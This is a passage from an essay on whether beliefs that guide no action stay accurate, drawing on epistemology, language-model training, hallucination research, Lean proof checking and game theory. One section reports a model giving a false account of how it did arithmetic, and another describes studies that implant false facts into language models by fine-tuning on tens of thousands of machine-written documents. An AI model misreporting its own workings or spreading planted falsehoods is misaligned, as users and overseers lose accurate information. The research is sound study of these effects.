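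In practice, the purist and the pragmatist disagree less than one might expect. On Levinstein's account, an agent that thinks it could face any threshold, however remote the chance, will use a strictly proper rule and so assign some expected loss to every error. The loss vanishes only when the agent is certain that no decision will come. Both sides could therefore want Mill Lane corrected before the first canal parcel, though they would disagree about the statue.

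Accuracy also takes time and memory, because beliefs have to be formed and kept. Gilbert Harman (1984), in *Logic and Reasoning*, pointed out that anyone's beliefs logically imply endless further claims, most of them pointless. He wrote that memorizing as many as possible would be "a terrible waste of time", because the mind is finite and one does not want to clutter it with trivialities. His advice concerns *explicit* beliefs, the ones a mind stores. Most of us believe that 10,002 + 1 = 10,003 without having stored it, and implicit beliefs like this take up no memory.

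Harman developed the idea in his 1986 book *Change in View*, where he advised people to take on a new belief only when they care whether it is true. As Feldman (1989) explains in a review, Harman also thought people should not try to remember their original reasons for their beliefs, since this too would be clutter. They should give up a belief only when they positively believe their reasons for it were bad. This saves memory, but it makes idle errors harder to remove. Someone who has forgotten which book gave the wrong length for a river will not think to drop the figure when they hear that the book was unreliable.

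Jane Friedman took the advice further in *Junk Beliefs and Interest-Driven Epistemology*. Her abstract calls Harman's norm widely endorsed and argues that it has "fairly dramatic consequences". *In Defense of Clutter* (Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota, 2022), which argues against her version of the norm, describes it as a ban on believing anything about a subject that is *junk* for the believer. A subject is junk for a person at a given time if having beliefs or knowledge about it would serve none of their interests. Friedman concludes that evidence alone cannot make a belief permissible, because permissibility also depends on the person's interests.

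Junk overlaps with idle questions but isn't the same thing. Curiosity is an interest, so the age of a statue is not junk for a tourist who wants to know it, even if the tourist will never act on the answer. A harmless error isn't necessarily about junk either. A pessimist who carries an umbrella may wrongly expect rain without harm, but whether it will rain is still a good question for him. Friedman's rule forbids true beliefs about junk as much as false ones. If we applied it to the robot, changing 1880 to 1925 would be no improvement, and the robot should delete the date instead.

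Balcerak Jackson and colleagues think this rule is too strict. Suppose you have good evidence that it will rain, and that if it rains your neighbour will take an umbrella to work. You have no interest in the umbrella, but you idly wonder whether your neighbour will take it. There seems to be nothing wrong with concluding that they will. A defender of Friedman could reply that wondering about the question gives you an interest in it, but then "interest" no longer means anything practical, and the rule excludes nothing that you happen to wonder about.

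They add that there is nothing wrong with remembering that a burner on your old stove ran hot, although you have since moved house. Storage may not be scarce enough to worry about, and useless beliefs may do more harm by slowing down memory or making it less reliable. They would rather apply the advice to *asking*. People shouldn't put effort into junk questions, but if they do ask one, they should answer it according to the evidence. In their example, someone has to read a book of bird trivia closely because it contains hidden directions to a large sum of money. The reader does nothing wrong by picking up facts about birds, but would waste effort by stopping to wonder whether barnacle geese lay more eggs than northern shovelers.

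This seems the most sensible position for idle errors. It explains why nobody needs to look up the statue's date, and also why someone who considers the question in front of the plaque should not answer 1880. Simion defends a stricter view in *Resistance to Evidence*. She argues that we have a duty to form and update beliefs on evidence that is available and undefeated, meaning that nothing else we have cancels its support. By that standard, a person who walks past the plaque every day and keeps the old date has failed in a duty, even if the question never interested them.

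Feldman complains that Harman never makes clear what goal these duties serve. He asks whether you ought to form lots of trivial beliefs if your boss rewards people for holding them. The complaint matters more for a machine than for a person, because a machine's makers choose its goal. The date of the statue is junk for a robot that only delivers parcels. If the makers later want it to answer passers-by's questions as well, a robot that had followed Friedman's rule won't have learned such facts.

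## Can prediction alone correct a belief?

An astronomer photographs the same patch of sky every clear night. She expects a comet to pass close to a certain star on Tuesday, but it gets there on Thursday. None of her plans depended on the date, and she would have taken the same photographs whatever she believed about the comet. She still learns that she had its orbit wrong.

According to the main rival to the pragmatist view, a belief is tested whenever it leads someone to expect an observation, whether or not they act on it. Yudkowsky defended this view in *Making beliefs pay rent (in anticipated experiences)* (2007). He starts from the puzzle of whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it. One person says yes, because the air vibrates, and another says no, because nobody has an experience of hearing. But if they had left a recorder by the tree, both would expect to hear the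 same thing when they played it back. If they would also expect the same readings from every other instrument, they are probably arguing only about the word "sound".

Several beliefs can together produce an expectation of an experience, though most beliefs are not such expectations themselves. Yudkowsky imagines dropping a bowling ball off a tall building next to a clock. Someone who believes that the building is 120 metres high and that gravity accelerates the ball at 9.8 metres per second per second should expect the crash after √(2 × 120 / 9.8), or about 5 seconds. If the building is really 180 metres high, the crash comes about a second late. As with failed actions, one late crash doesn't show whether the belief about height or the belief about gravity is false.

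Yudkowsky calls a belief *floating* if it connects only to other beliefs and never to an experience. In his example, a professor teaches that an invented author, Wulky Wilkinsen, is "retropositional", which readers can supposedly tell from the "alienated resublimation" in his books. All the professor can say about resublimation is that retropositional authors have it, so a reader has nothing to look for on the page. Yudkowsky's advice is to get rid of such beliefs. (Moral beliefs may lead to no particular expectations either, so the advice is most plausible for beliefs about facts.)

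Yudkowsky notes that even the belief about Wilkinsen leads to one expectation, which is that a student had better remember it for the quiz. The quiz tests whether the student knows what the professor thinks, so the student could pass even if the professor were wrong.

### How next-token training works

Language models start out in much the same position as this student. In *pretraining*, developers train a neural network to predict a huge collection of text, producing a *base model*. They first split the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the opening of a text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The log loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigned to the token that actually comes next. Gradient descent adjusts the network to reduce this loss, and the process repeats across the whole collection.

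Suppose a text begins "The sculptor finished the statue in" and continues with "1925", which we can treat as one token. The network gives 1880 a probability of 0.6 and 1925 only 0.1. Its loss is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. If it had given 1925 a probability of 0.6, the loss would have been about 0.5.

The formula contains only the probability of the right token, but training affects the others too, because the network computes its probabilities from a score for each token and the probabilities must add up to 1. Training pushes the right token's score up with a strength of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. It pushes each wrong token's score down with a strength equal to that token's probability, which is 0.6 for 1880 and almost nothing for a token the network had practically ruled out. Training therefore pushes each credence about the next word in proportion to how wrong it was. Because log loss is a proper scoring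 rule, these pushes balance out on average only when the credences match how often each token actually follows.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that pretraining should make base models *calibrated*. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days for which they forecast a 70 per cent chance, and so on for other percentages. The argument establishes a weaker version of this, which concerns the set of all responses to which a model gives more than some fixed probability. If the model produces responses in this set more often than they occur in the training text, scaling down their probabilities slightly would lower the loss. Training should therefore make the two frequencies nearly equal, provided the model is flexible enough to make such adjustments. The paper also reprints measurements of OpenAI's GPT-4, which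 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning.

The model doesn't have to act for this correction to happen. Its guess doesn't affect which word comes next in the text, and the training program reveals that word whatever the model predicted. So during pretraining, a base model can't avoid evidence of its mistakes, as the robot does by staying out of the alley. But this correction stops when training ends, and after that the model can mispredict a word without any change to its network.

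### When the text is wrong

Training compares the model's probabilities with what people wrote, so it corrects a belief about the statue only to the extent that the writers were right about it. Suppose seven out of ten texts give the date as 1925, which is correct, and the other three give 1880. The average loss is lowest, at 0.61, for a model that gives 1925 a probability of 0.7 and 1880 a probability of 0.3. A model that gives 1925 a probability of 0.95 and 1880 the remaining 0.05 has a higher average loss, 0.93. If every writer had copied 1880 from the same guidebook, training would lead the model to assign a high probability to the wrong date, and the error would not raise the loss.

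Kalai and colleagues count copied errors ("garbage in, garbage out") among the causes of false output, and cite several studies in which models repeated mistakes from their training text. However, a model can predict a false sentence without believing it. It has to represent what flat-earthers think to predict the next line on a flat-earth website, but it can also represent the Earth as round, which helps it predict flight times between Sydney and Santiago. A false belief about the statue's date is harder to correct this way because there may be no other text whose wording depends on the true date.

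Developers can also influence which of two rival claims a model asserts. After pretraining, they train the base model further to give the kinds of answers they want, which is called *post-training*. According to Kalai and colleagues, this reduces some copied errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. That correction comes from people who already know the popular claim is false, and someone has to think to check it.

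### Facts that are too rare to learn

Other facts, such as birthdays, appear too rarely in the text for a model to learn them, and follow no pattern that would let it work them out. Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in the autumn.

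Researchers call such plausible falsehoods *hallucinations*. Kalai and Santosh Vempala had already argued in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that a model that predicts text well should produce them even under ideal conditions. Their argument builds on an estimate that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. If a model is trained on 1,000 statements about people's birthdays, and 200 of them concern someone who appears nowhere else in the set, Turing's estimate of the chance that the next statement is about somebody new is 200 in 1,000, or 20 per cent. A calibrated model will give birthdays for new people about that often. It has no data on those birthdays, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong, so about 20 per cent of its statements will be false. The facts that appear once serve to estimate how many facts are missing from the training data, and need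 not be the ones the model gets wrong.

The 2025 paper extends the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99 per cent,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, and s is the share of them that answer a question no other example answers. The number of wrong answers to each question, m, is 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures how far the model is from being calibrated. If s is 0.2, δ is 0 and there are 100 million examples, the error rate must be at least 18 per cent. With a million examples this minimum drops to about 8 per cent, so the formula is most informative for very large collections of text.

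The theorem assumes that the right answers are random and unrelated to each other, which suits birthdays but not chemistry. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, points out that one version of the 2023 bound gives no information if the collection is too large compared with the number of statements it leaves out. This limitation disappears with a further assumption about how probable those statements are.

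A model can hallucinate a birthday without holding a false belief about it. If it has no information about a person's birthday, the best it can do is give each date a credence of 1/365, for an average loss of ln 365, or about 5.9. Those credences are reasonable, and the falsehood appears only when the model has to produce a date and picks one. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, show the same thing with a model from their company, Anthropic. When they had it continue the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". Asked the question as a chat assistant, it replied that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name. "Pickleball" was a bad answer but a sensible prediction, because most sentences that start this way end with a sport.

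Post-training can teach a model to admit ignorance, as it did here, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests on which developers compete discourage it. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing has a better expected score than declining whenever the guess might be right. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined give no credit for declining. They suggest telling the model that it will lose t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a chosen confidence threshold. At t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points, so an answer with credence c has an expected score of c − 9(1 − c). This is above zero, the score for declining, only if c is above 0.9, so answering has a decision threshold, as carrying an umbrella does.

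Leading models still vary widely in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks them factual questions on many subjects. It then takes the questions a model failed to answer correctly and calculates how often the model guessed instead of declining, which it calls the "hallucination rate". *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (late October 2026) gives rates of 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gives 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 per cent for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

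These rates cover only the questions a model didn't answer correctly, so they don't mean that most of GPT-6.2 Astra's answers are false. A model that answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 59 per cent of the other 40 gives about 24 false answers. Only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly than Astra. The comparison is rough, because the firm ran the Claude and GPT models at their maximum effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at a lower setting. Still, all these companies pretrain their models to predict text, so differences this large probably come mostly from post-training. Prediction leaves a model uncertain about rare facts, and what its developers reward afterwards affects whether it expresses that uncertainty.

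### A false account of its own arithmetic

Text prediction is a particularly poor test of what a model believes about itself. Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024, adds 36 and 59. They built a second network that approximates the model using more interpretable parts, called *features*, and traced how these influence one another. They found two parallel processes that together produce 95. One estimates the size of the answer by adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get something near 92. The other finds the last digit using a memorised table in which 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5.

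There is some evidence that Claude uses this table. The feature for adding 6 and 9 also became active when the model predicted the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

The researchers also asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach addition this way, but when the researchers traced how Claude got 95 in this conversation, they found the same features as before.

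Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to Claude having learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learned to add because training strengthened whatever internal processes gave the right sums. It learned to explain addition by imitating the explanations in its training text, which usually describe carrying. The people who wrote them were not describing Claude, so an accurate account of its two parallel processes would have predicted their words less accurately, and in this case log loss favours the false account.

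Correcting Claude's account of how it does arithmetic would probably not improve its arithmetic, since the account seems to play no part in the calculation. But the belief still determines what Claude tells someone who asks. That person is unlikely to correct it, because the explanation describes a sound method that gives the right answer. Only someone who can look inside the network would see that Claude didn't use that method.

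It is hard to tell how common such mistakes are. The researchers say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they offer their examples as proof that certain mechanisms exist, not that those mechanisms are typical. Developers could in principle train a model on the differences between its self-descriptions and its traced workings, but they would have to build that test themselves because ordinary text doesn't contain the answers.

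### Checking proofs that have no practical use

Sometimes a program can supply the answers. Many theorems have no practical use, so a false belief about one of them may never cause an action to fail. But a computer can check a proof without anyone using the theorem.

Mathematicians mostly do this with Lean, which *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes as a programming language and proof assistant. A person or an AI writes the theorem and every step of its proof as code, and Lean accepts the proof only if each step follows by fixed rules. An AI that expects its proof to pass can therefore discover that it was wrong, as the astronomer did. This kind of feedback dates back to at least 2022, when *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (OpenAI, 2022) described a neural network that had learned to prove some high-school competition problems in Lean.

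In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model addressed 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error broke the argument of one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. One of the three was about the algebraicity of Weil classes on split abelian eightfolds, so it seems unlikely that the mistake would ever have caused a machine to fail.

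About 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the withdrawn ones did, according to the Lean blog Xena in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). This is weak evidence that Lean keeps errors out, because the three withdrawals go back to a single mistake. More than half of the papers had no code, so that mistake could easily have fallen among them by chance. The better reason to trust Lean is that a proof with a wrong sign in a step that matters will not normally pass its check.

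Lean tests the statement in the code, though, which may differ from what the author meant. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n, where n is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so the statement is false when a, b and c are all 0. Lean would reject any proof of it, but it accepts the statement itself as properly written code. Similarly, for about 38 of the 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did. The code for a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem open since 1960, proves only one of the paper's corollaries.

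Someone who reads Lean can usually spot such a mismatch, but not always. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Stating the theorem takes about 5,600 lines of definitions, which an AI wrote. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, which fit none of the list's regular families. The best evidence by far that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. A mistake in one of the definitions would probably have made the theorem false, and then Lean should have rejected every attempt at a proof.

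## Do tested beliefs keep untested ones accurate?

Suppose the statue in the square shows a pilot standing beside her aeroplane. The parcel robot believes the statue dates from 1880, and neither its deliveries nor its predictions test that date. But if the robot also knows that aeroplanes are a twentieth-century invention, it has enough information to work out that 1880 is wrong.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that experiments always test beliefs in groups. Léon Foucault had shown in 1850 that light travels more slowly in water than in air, which contradicted Newton's theory that light consists of particles. Duhem pointed out that the prediction also depended on assumptions about how matter acts on those particles, so any of these might have been wrong instead. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), the American philosopher W. V. Quine extended this view, called *holism*,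 to all our beliefs. He compared them to a web that touches experience only at its edges. An unexpected experience can lead us to revise beliefs far from the edge, but we always have some choice about which ones to change.

Holism allows idle beliefs to be tested, because a belief that predicts nothing by itself may contradict others that do. But it also means that an agent may lower its confidence in the wrong belief. Suppose the robot has a credence of 0.9 that the statue dates from 1880 and 0.8 that the figure is a pilot, and nothing else connects the two claims. It then learns that aeroplanes were invented after 1880, so the claims can't both be true. Its credence in 1880 should fall to 0.64, but its credence that the figure is a pilot should fall to 0.29. The true belief, that the figure is a pilot, loses more credence because the robot held it less firmly. If the robot had started with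 a credence of 0.99 that the figure is a pilot, its credence in 1880 would have dropped to 0.08. Well-tested beliefs are therefore the best at correcting others, since an agent has reason to hold them firmly.

Some false beliefs contradict almost nothing else we believe. We could be wrong about a stranger's birthday by a week without contradicting anything else we know. Even when there is a contradiction, someone has to notice it, and no agent can check every combination of its beliefs. A million beliefs form about 500 billion pairs, and the mistake about the statue only shows up when the robot considers three beliefs together.

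### Shared machinery

An untested belief may also be accurate because the agent formed it in the same way as beliefs that are tested. Suppose a program made the robot's map by reading a scanned city directory. If the program often mistook a 3 for an 8, the robot would keep going to the wrong houses, and the robot's makers would repair the program. The repair would also help the program read the dates of statues, even if nobody was thinking about statues. Yudkowsky relies on this kind of effect when he expects training to repair faulty ways of forming beliefs.

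But the repair only helps with what the program reads afterwards, so a date it has already misread stays wrong until it reads the page again. We can also use its success with house numbers to work out how often it makes mistakes, but not where they are. If it misreads one number in a thousand and the map contains 20,000 dates, about 20 will be wrong, and deliveries won't show which. Even a program that reads perfectly will copy any mistakes in the directory.

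### Does natural selection favour true beliefs?

Philosophers have debated whether this sort of reason makes human minds reliable. Alvin Plantinga holds that natural selection rewards useful behaviour, whether or not the beliefs behind it are true. In *Warrant and Proper Function* (1993), he imagines a prehistoric man, Paul, whose false beliefs save him from a tiger. Paul thinks the tiger is a friendly cat and wants to stroke it, but he also thinks the best way to stroke it is to run away, so he does. Plantinga concludes that anyone who accepts both evolution and naturalism, the view that there are no gods or other supernatural beings, has reason to distrust all their beliefs, including their belief in evolution and naturalism.

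Boudry and Vlerick (2014), in *Natural Selection Does Care about Truth*, reply that Plantinga confuses surviving without beliefs with surviving on false ones. Bacteria survive without beliefs, but it doesn't follow that an animal that steers by its beliefs can survive when they are false. Similarly, most organisms do well without wings, but most birds still need good ones. They add that believing a mushroom is safe leads someone to eat it whether or not it is poisonous, but eating it is only good for them if the belief is true. Selection can therefore favour brains that correctly judge which mushrooms are safe.

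Stories like Paul's also leave out how much else the believer has to get right. Van Leeuwen's *The Factual Belief Fallacy* discusses a banker who is usually late and benefits from thinking that a 3.15 meeting starts at 3.00. The mistake helps him only because he is right about what a clock is, where he works and which room to go to.

Natural selection doesn't directly favour the true version of a belief over the false one when the belief guides no action. If these beliefs are mostly accurate, it must be because the brain forms them in the same way as beliefs that do guide action, such as those about mushrooms and tigers. Boudry and Vlerick cite an argument by Evan Fales that brains use too much energy to have evolved unless beliefs affected behaviour. This is a good reason to think that beliefs in general are useful, but it doesn't show that each one is.

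A way of thinking can also work well in everyday life and fail elsewhere. People tend to assume that every species has a fixed inner nature. This helps them make quick guesses about an unfamiliar snake, but it misleads them about how species change over millions of years. Scientists corrected the mistake by collecting fossils, building instruments, comparing predictions with observations and passing on what they learned. Boudry and Vlerick use this example, and they don't credit natural selection with the correction. So even these defenders of evolved reason think that beliefs remote from survival need further tests, which people have to create themselves.

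McKay and Dennett, in *The Evolution of Misbelief* (2009), ask whether any false beliefs could be useful in themselves, rather than just by-products of a useful way of thinking. One candidate is an animal's belief that safe food is poisonous. Missing a meal is usually better than eating poison, so a bias towards caution may be useful. But the animal can avoid the food without believing it is poisonous, just as people look both ways before crossing a road they think is empty.

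They conclude that the best candidates are *positive illusions*, such as unrealistic optimism about one's health. In a study of men with AIDS in the late 1980s, those who most fully accepted that they would die typically died nine months earlier than those who accepted it least. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for age, symptoms and several other factors. Optimism may have helped by calming the body's response to stress. If so, a belief could affect survival without guiding any choice.

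McKay and Dennett also suggest that evolution should favour flattering beliefs wherever experience is unlikely to contradict them. If this conjecture is right, errors in untested beliefs are not random. Because no test keeps these beliefs accurate, even a weak pressure could push many of them in the same direction. McKay and Dennett still think that true beliefs usually help survival.

### Beliefs that people keep apart

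Holism helps less if the mind keeps some beliefs separate from the rest. Sperber (1997), in *Intuitive and Reflective Beliefs*, argues that human minds do this all the time. He calls a belief *intuitive* if the mind uses it freely as a premise in any reasoning. For example, if you see leaves under a tree, you can immediately conclude that the tree has lost its leaves. A person holds a *reflective* belief inside another belief that supports it, such as the belief that a trustworthy person said it.

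In one of his examples, a girl hears her science teacher say there are millions of suns in the universe. Until now, she has thought "Sun" named a single object. She trusts her teacher, so she stores something like "my teacher says that there are millions of 'suns', whatever that means". She will repeat the claim and agree with it, but she can't use it freely because she doesn't yet have the concept. By contrast, a traveller who hears that the last train leaves at 11.45 understands this completely, and can remember the time after forgetting who told them.

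Sperber thinks this separation is sensible, because people who reasoned freely with half-understood ideas might contradict themselves without noticing. But the separation also makes those ideas harder to correct. If Lisa has misunderstood her teacher, she may never discover the mistake from what else she knows about the sky.

Some reflective beliefs are tested. Sperber counts most scientific beliefs as reflective, and these are usually supported by arguments that others can check. Anyone can check that 9,139 is 13 × 19 × 37 by multiplying the numbers, even though few people can see it at a glance.

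In *Reflective Beliefs*, Mercier (2017) applies the distinction to religion. A belief that there is a table in the living room affects where people walk, where they put the dishes and how many guests they invite. But Christians who believe that God knows everything may still try to hide their thoughts from him, or picture him listening to one prayer after another. Mercier thinks their belief stays reflective because people normally assume that anyone with a mind has limited knowledge.

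Van Leeuwen goes further and argues that many religious beliefs involve a different attitude, which he calls *religious credence* (not credence in the sense of a degree of belief). He contrasts it with *factual belief*, the attitude we have towards clocks and meeting rooms. He compares the two to separate maps, one of which shows a wafer where the other shows the flesh of Jesus. The banker will change his factual belief about where the meeting is as soon as he gets an email about a new room, but religious credences may follow different rules.

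Van Leeuwen's critics think religious and factual beliefs are the same kind of belief. In *Disbelief in Belief* (2016), Maarten Boudry and Jerry Coyne argue that religious people often act on what they profess, and that incoherence and resistance to evidence are common in all kinds of irrational beliefs. Neil Levy argues in *Religious Beliefs Are Factual Beliefs* (2017) that ordinary beliefs can also guide people in one setting but not another. If the critics are right, the problem is wider than Van Leeuwen suggests, because everyday beliefs can become isolated too.

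Some delusions are extreme examples of beliefs that guide little action. People with Capgras delusion say that an impostor has replaced someone they love, but McKay and Dennett report that they rarely tell the police that the real person is missing. People who say they are Napoleon seldom try to command troops. Both groups avoid many of the failures that would follow if they acted on what they say. Other patients do act on their delusions, sometimes violently.

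Philosophers and psychiatrists disagree about whether to call these delusions beliefs. Gregory Currie thinks that a patient may imagine something and mistake the imagining for a belief. Either way, the patient keeps making the claim. Inaction can't fully explain this persistence, because delusions also survive direct evidence and other people's arguments against them.

### False facts implanted in language models

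Researchers can study isolation more directly in language models by giving a model a false belief and seeing what else changes. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this in *Believe It or Not* using *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further on selected text. For each of 24 false claims, they had another model write about 40,000 documents that treated the claim as true, including news articles and textbook passages. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. The claims ranged from plausible ones about recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

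One claim was that cakes usually bake at 450°F, when the true figure is about 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, to discuss safety in commercial bakeries and to estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. The fine-tuned models usually applied the false claims in practical tasks like writing the oven code, except for the most absurd claims. The false beliefs also affected answers on more distant subjects. For example, the claim about gravity changed a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

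Slocum and colleagues found that a false belief spread less when the model learned it from less varied documents. With the same number of documents, the model still gave the false answer to direct questions but used the claim much less in other contexts. This suggests that a model may keep a fact fairly isolated if its training text always presents the fact in the same way.

The effects of direct editing, which changes the part of a network that seems to store a particular fact, spread even less. *SUIT* (2025) compares three editing methods on 100 changes to facts about well-known subjects. The edited models were right about what logically followed from the new fact in only 19 to 26 per cent of tests.

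The fine-tuned models' many true beliefs rarely corrected the false one they conflicted with, although holism might lead us to expect that they would. When Slocum and colleagues pointed out a contradiction, the models often argued that both claims could be true. Asking a model to reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, made little difference. Models changed sides during their reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases, and when the false claim was plausible, most of these switches were from the truth to the falsehood.

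Beliefs that contradicted basic science were less secure. A model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. The model apparently had enough information to reject the law, but did so only when the question prompted it to check.

Models also gave up many false beliefs when a web search returned an accurate account. But the original models, which had never been trained on the falsehoods, moved towards them about as readily when a search returned a false account. The models seem to have been influenced more by what the search results said than by whether it fitted with what they already knew. This makes the corrections less reassuring than if the models had recognized the better evidence.

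These experiments probably make correction look harder than it usually is, since few of a model's ordinary mistakes are supported by 40,000 documents. Slocum and colleagues also note that developers may train later models to question their own beliefs. But in their tests, larger models resisted the false claims no better than smaller ones, so greater ability alone may not be enough to correct false beliefs.

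They also tried to keep the false claims from spreading by starting some documents with a warning that the text was written to make language models believe something false. The warnings weakened the most absurd beliefs but had little effect on plausible ones. Sperber denies that people automatically detach a claim from the context in which they heard it, but the models seem to have done so even when the claim came with a warning that it was false.

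Telling the model to pretend worked better. The researchers trained it on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend the claim was true. When they later removed the instruction, the model no longer asserted the claim. They think the training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary beliefs.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, provide some evidence that models use the same machinery for many beliefs. They asked models whether various things were real or fictional, including Hogwarts and an invented river called the Ondari. Models fine-tuned on a single false fact had become much worse at telling the difference, but they scored about the same as before on three standard tests of knowledge, science and mathematics. The training had damaged the shared machinery, and those tests did not reveal it. So a model that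 does well on useful tasks may still be inaccurate about other things.

### Which errors remain?

Whether tested beliefs can help the parcel robot depends on which of its three mistakes we consider. The statue's date is the easiest to correct if the statue shows a pilot, because the robot's firm beliefs then rule out 1880. The robot would still need some reason to compare those beliefs with the date. If the statue shows a horse, nothing else the robot knows may bear on the date, and the date's accuracy will depend on whether the directory was right and how well the program read it.

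Both kinds of help are possible for Mill Lane. If the robot knows that a railway crosses the district and that the railway's only bridge is on another street, it can work out that the lane doesn't reach the canal. If surveyors mapped the lane in the same way as the streets the robot uses, the robot's successful deliveries are some evidence that the map is right about the lane too. They are weaker evidence if the map of that district came from a different survey.

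The robot's belief that the alley behind the market is still closed is harder to correct. The entry was right when the robot made it, so there was no fault in how it formed the belief, and nothing else on the map implies that the alley has reopened. However well the robot reasons from what it already knows, it needs new information to correct this mistake.

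## Can an agent's own choices keep a false belief from being tested?

The parcel robot's false belief about the market alley keeps it out of the alley, where it would discover the mistake. Whether it ever goes there depends on what it expects to gain and lose by trying.

Suppose the robot has a credence of 0.95 that the alley is closed. If the alley is closed, driving there and turning back would add 3 minutes to the 12-minute run. If it is open, the robot would save 4 minutes. Trying the alley today would therefore add an expected 2.65 minutes (0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 4), so a robot that plans one day at a time will take the main road. It learns nothing about the alley on the way, so tomorrow it will do the same calculation and get the same answer. A robot that looked further ahead would see that finding the alley open would also save 4 minutes on every later morning. At its present credence,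 that is an expected saving of 0.2 minutes a day, so it should expect a trial to make up the lost time within two weeks.

### When is a trial worth its cost?

A simpler case shows how much an agent's patience can affect whether it tests a false belief. In every round, the agent chooses between option A, which pays 0.5, and option B, which pays either 1 every time or 0 every time. A single trial of B shows which. B in fact pays 1, but the agent gives that a credence of only 0.1.

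The agent expects 0.1 from trying B, which is 0.4 less than it would get from A. If B turns out to yield 1, the agent can switch to it and gain 0.5 in each later round. Since the agent's credence that B yields 1 is 0.1, the expected gain is 0.05 per later round.

The agent's *discount factor*, δ, determines how much those later rounds matter. It is the value the agent puts on a payoff in the next round as a fraction of the same payoff now. All the later rounds together count for δ + δ² + δ³ + …, which equals δ/(1 − δ). The trial is worthwhile if 0.05 × δ/(1 − δ) exceeds its expected loss of 0.4, which requires a discount factor above 8/9. An agent with a discount factor of 0.95 values the later gains at 0.95, so it tries B. An agent with a discount factor of 0.8 values them at only 0.2, so it sticks with A and loses 0.5 a round for ever.

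The impatient agent reasons correctly. Its credence of 0.1 may even have been sensible, if nine in ten options that look like B yield nothing. With a lower credence, the agent would have to be more patient to try B. At 0.01, it would need a discount factor above 98/99.

The opposite mistake, overestimating B, is soon corrected. If B pays 0 but the agent has a credence of 0.9 that B pays 1, the agent tries B in the first round, loses 0.5 and goes back to A. Trial and error therefore corrects excessive optimism much more reliably than excessive pessimism.

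### Self-confirming equilibrium

Economists have studied this problem using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others do. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) defines a stable pattern of play by two conditions. Each player's strategy is a best response to what that player believes about the others, and those beliefs are right about everything that happens when all the players follow their strategies. Beliefs about what would happen if someone played differently may be wrong, because nobody ever observes those outcomes.

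A *Nash equilibrium*, the standard idea of stability in game theory, also requires players to be right about what the others would do in situations that never arise.

The idea applies even to someone who plays alone against chance. *A framework for the analysis of self-confirming policies* (Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a woman who bets repeatedly on the colour of a ball from an urn. She knows that the urn holds 90 balls, each black, green or yellow, but not how many of each. She wins one euro if she names the right colour, and afterwards learns only whether she won. The urn holds 45 black balls, 35 green and 10 yellow.

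Suppose she keeps betting on green. She wins 39 per cent of the time and eventually works out, correctly, that 35 balls are green. If she assumes that the other 55 are split about evenly between black and yellow, she will think 27 or 28 are black, so green looks like the best bet. In fact black would win half the time, so she makes about 11 cents a round less than she could. Her wins and losses match her predictions, so nothing she sees gives her a reason to change. If someone showed her each ball after the draw, she would soon find out about the black ones, whatever she bet on.

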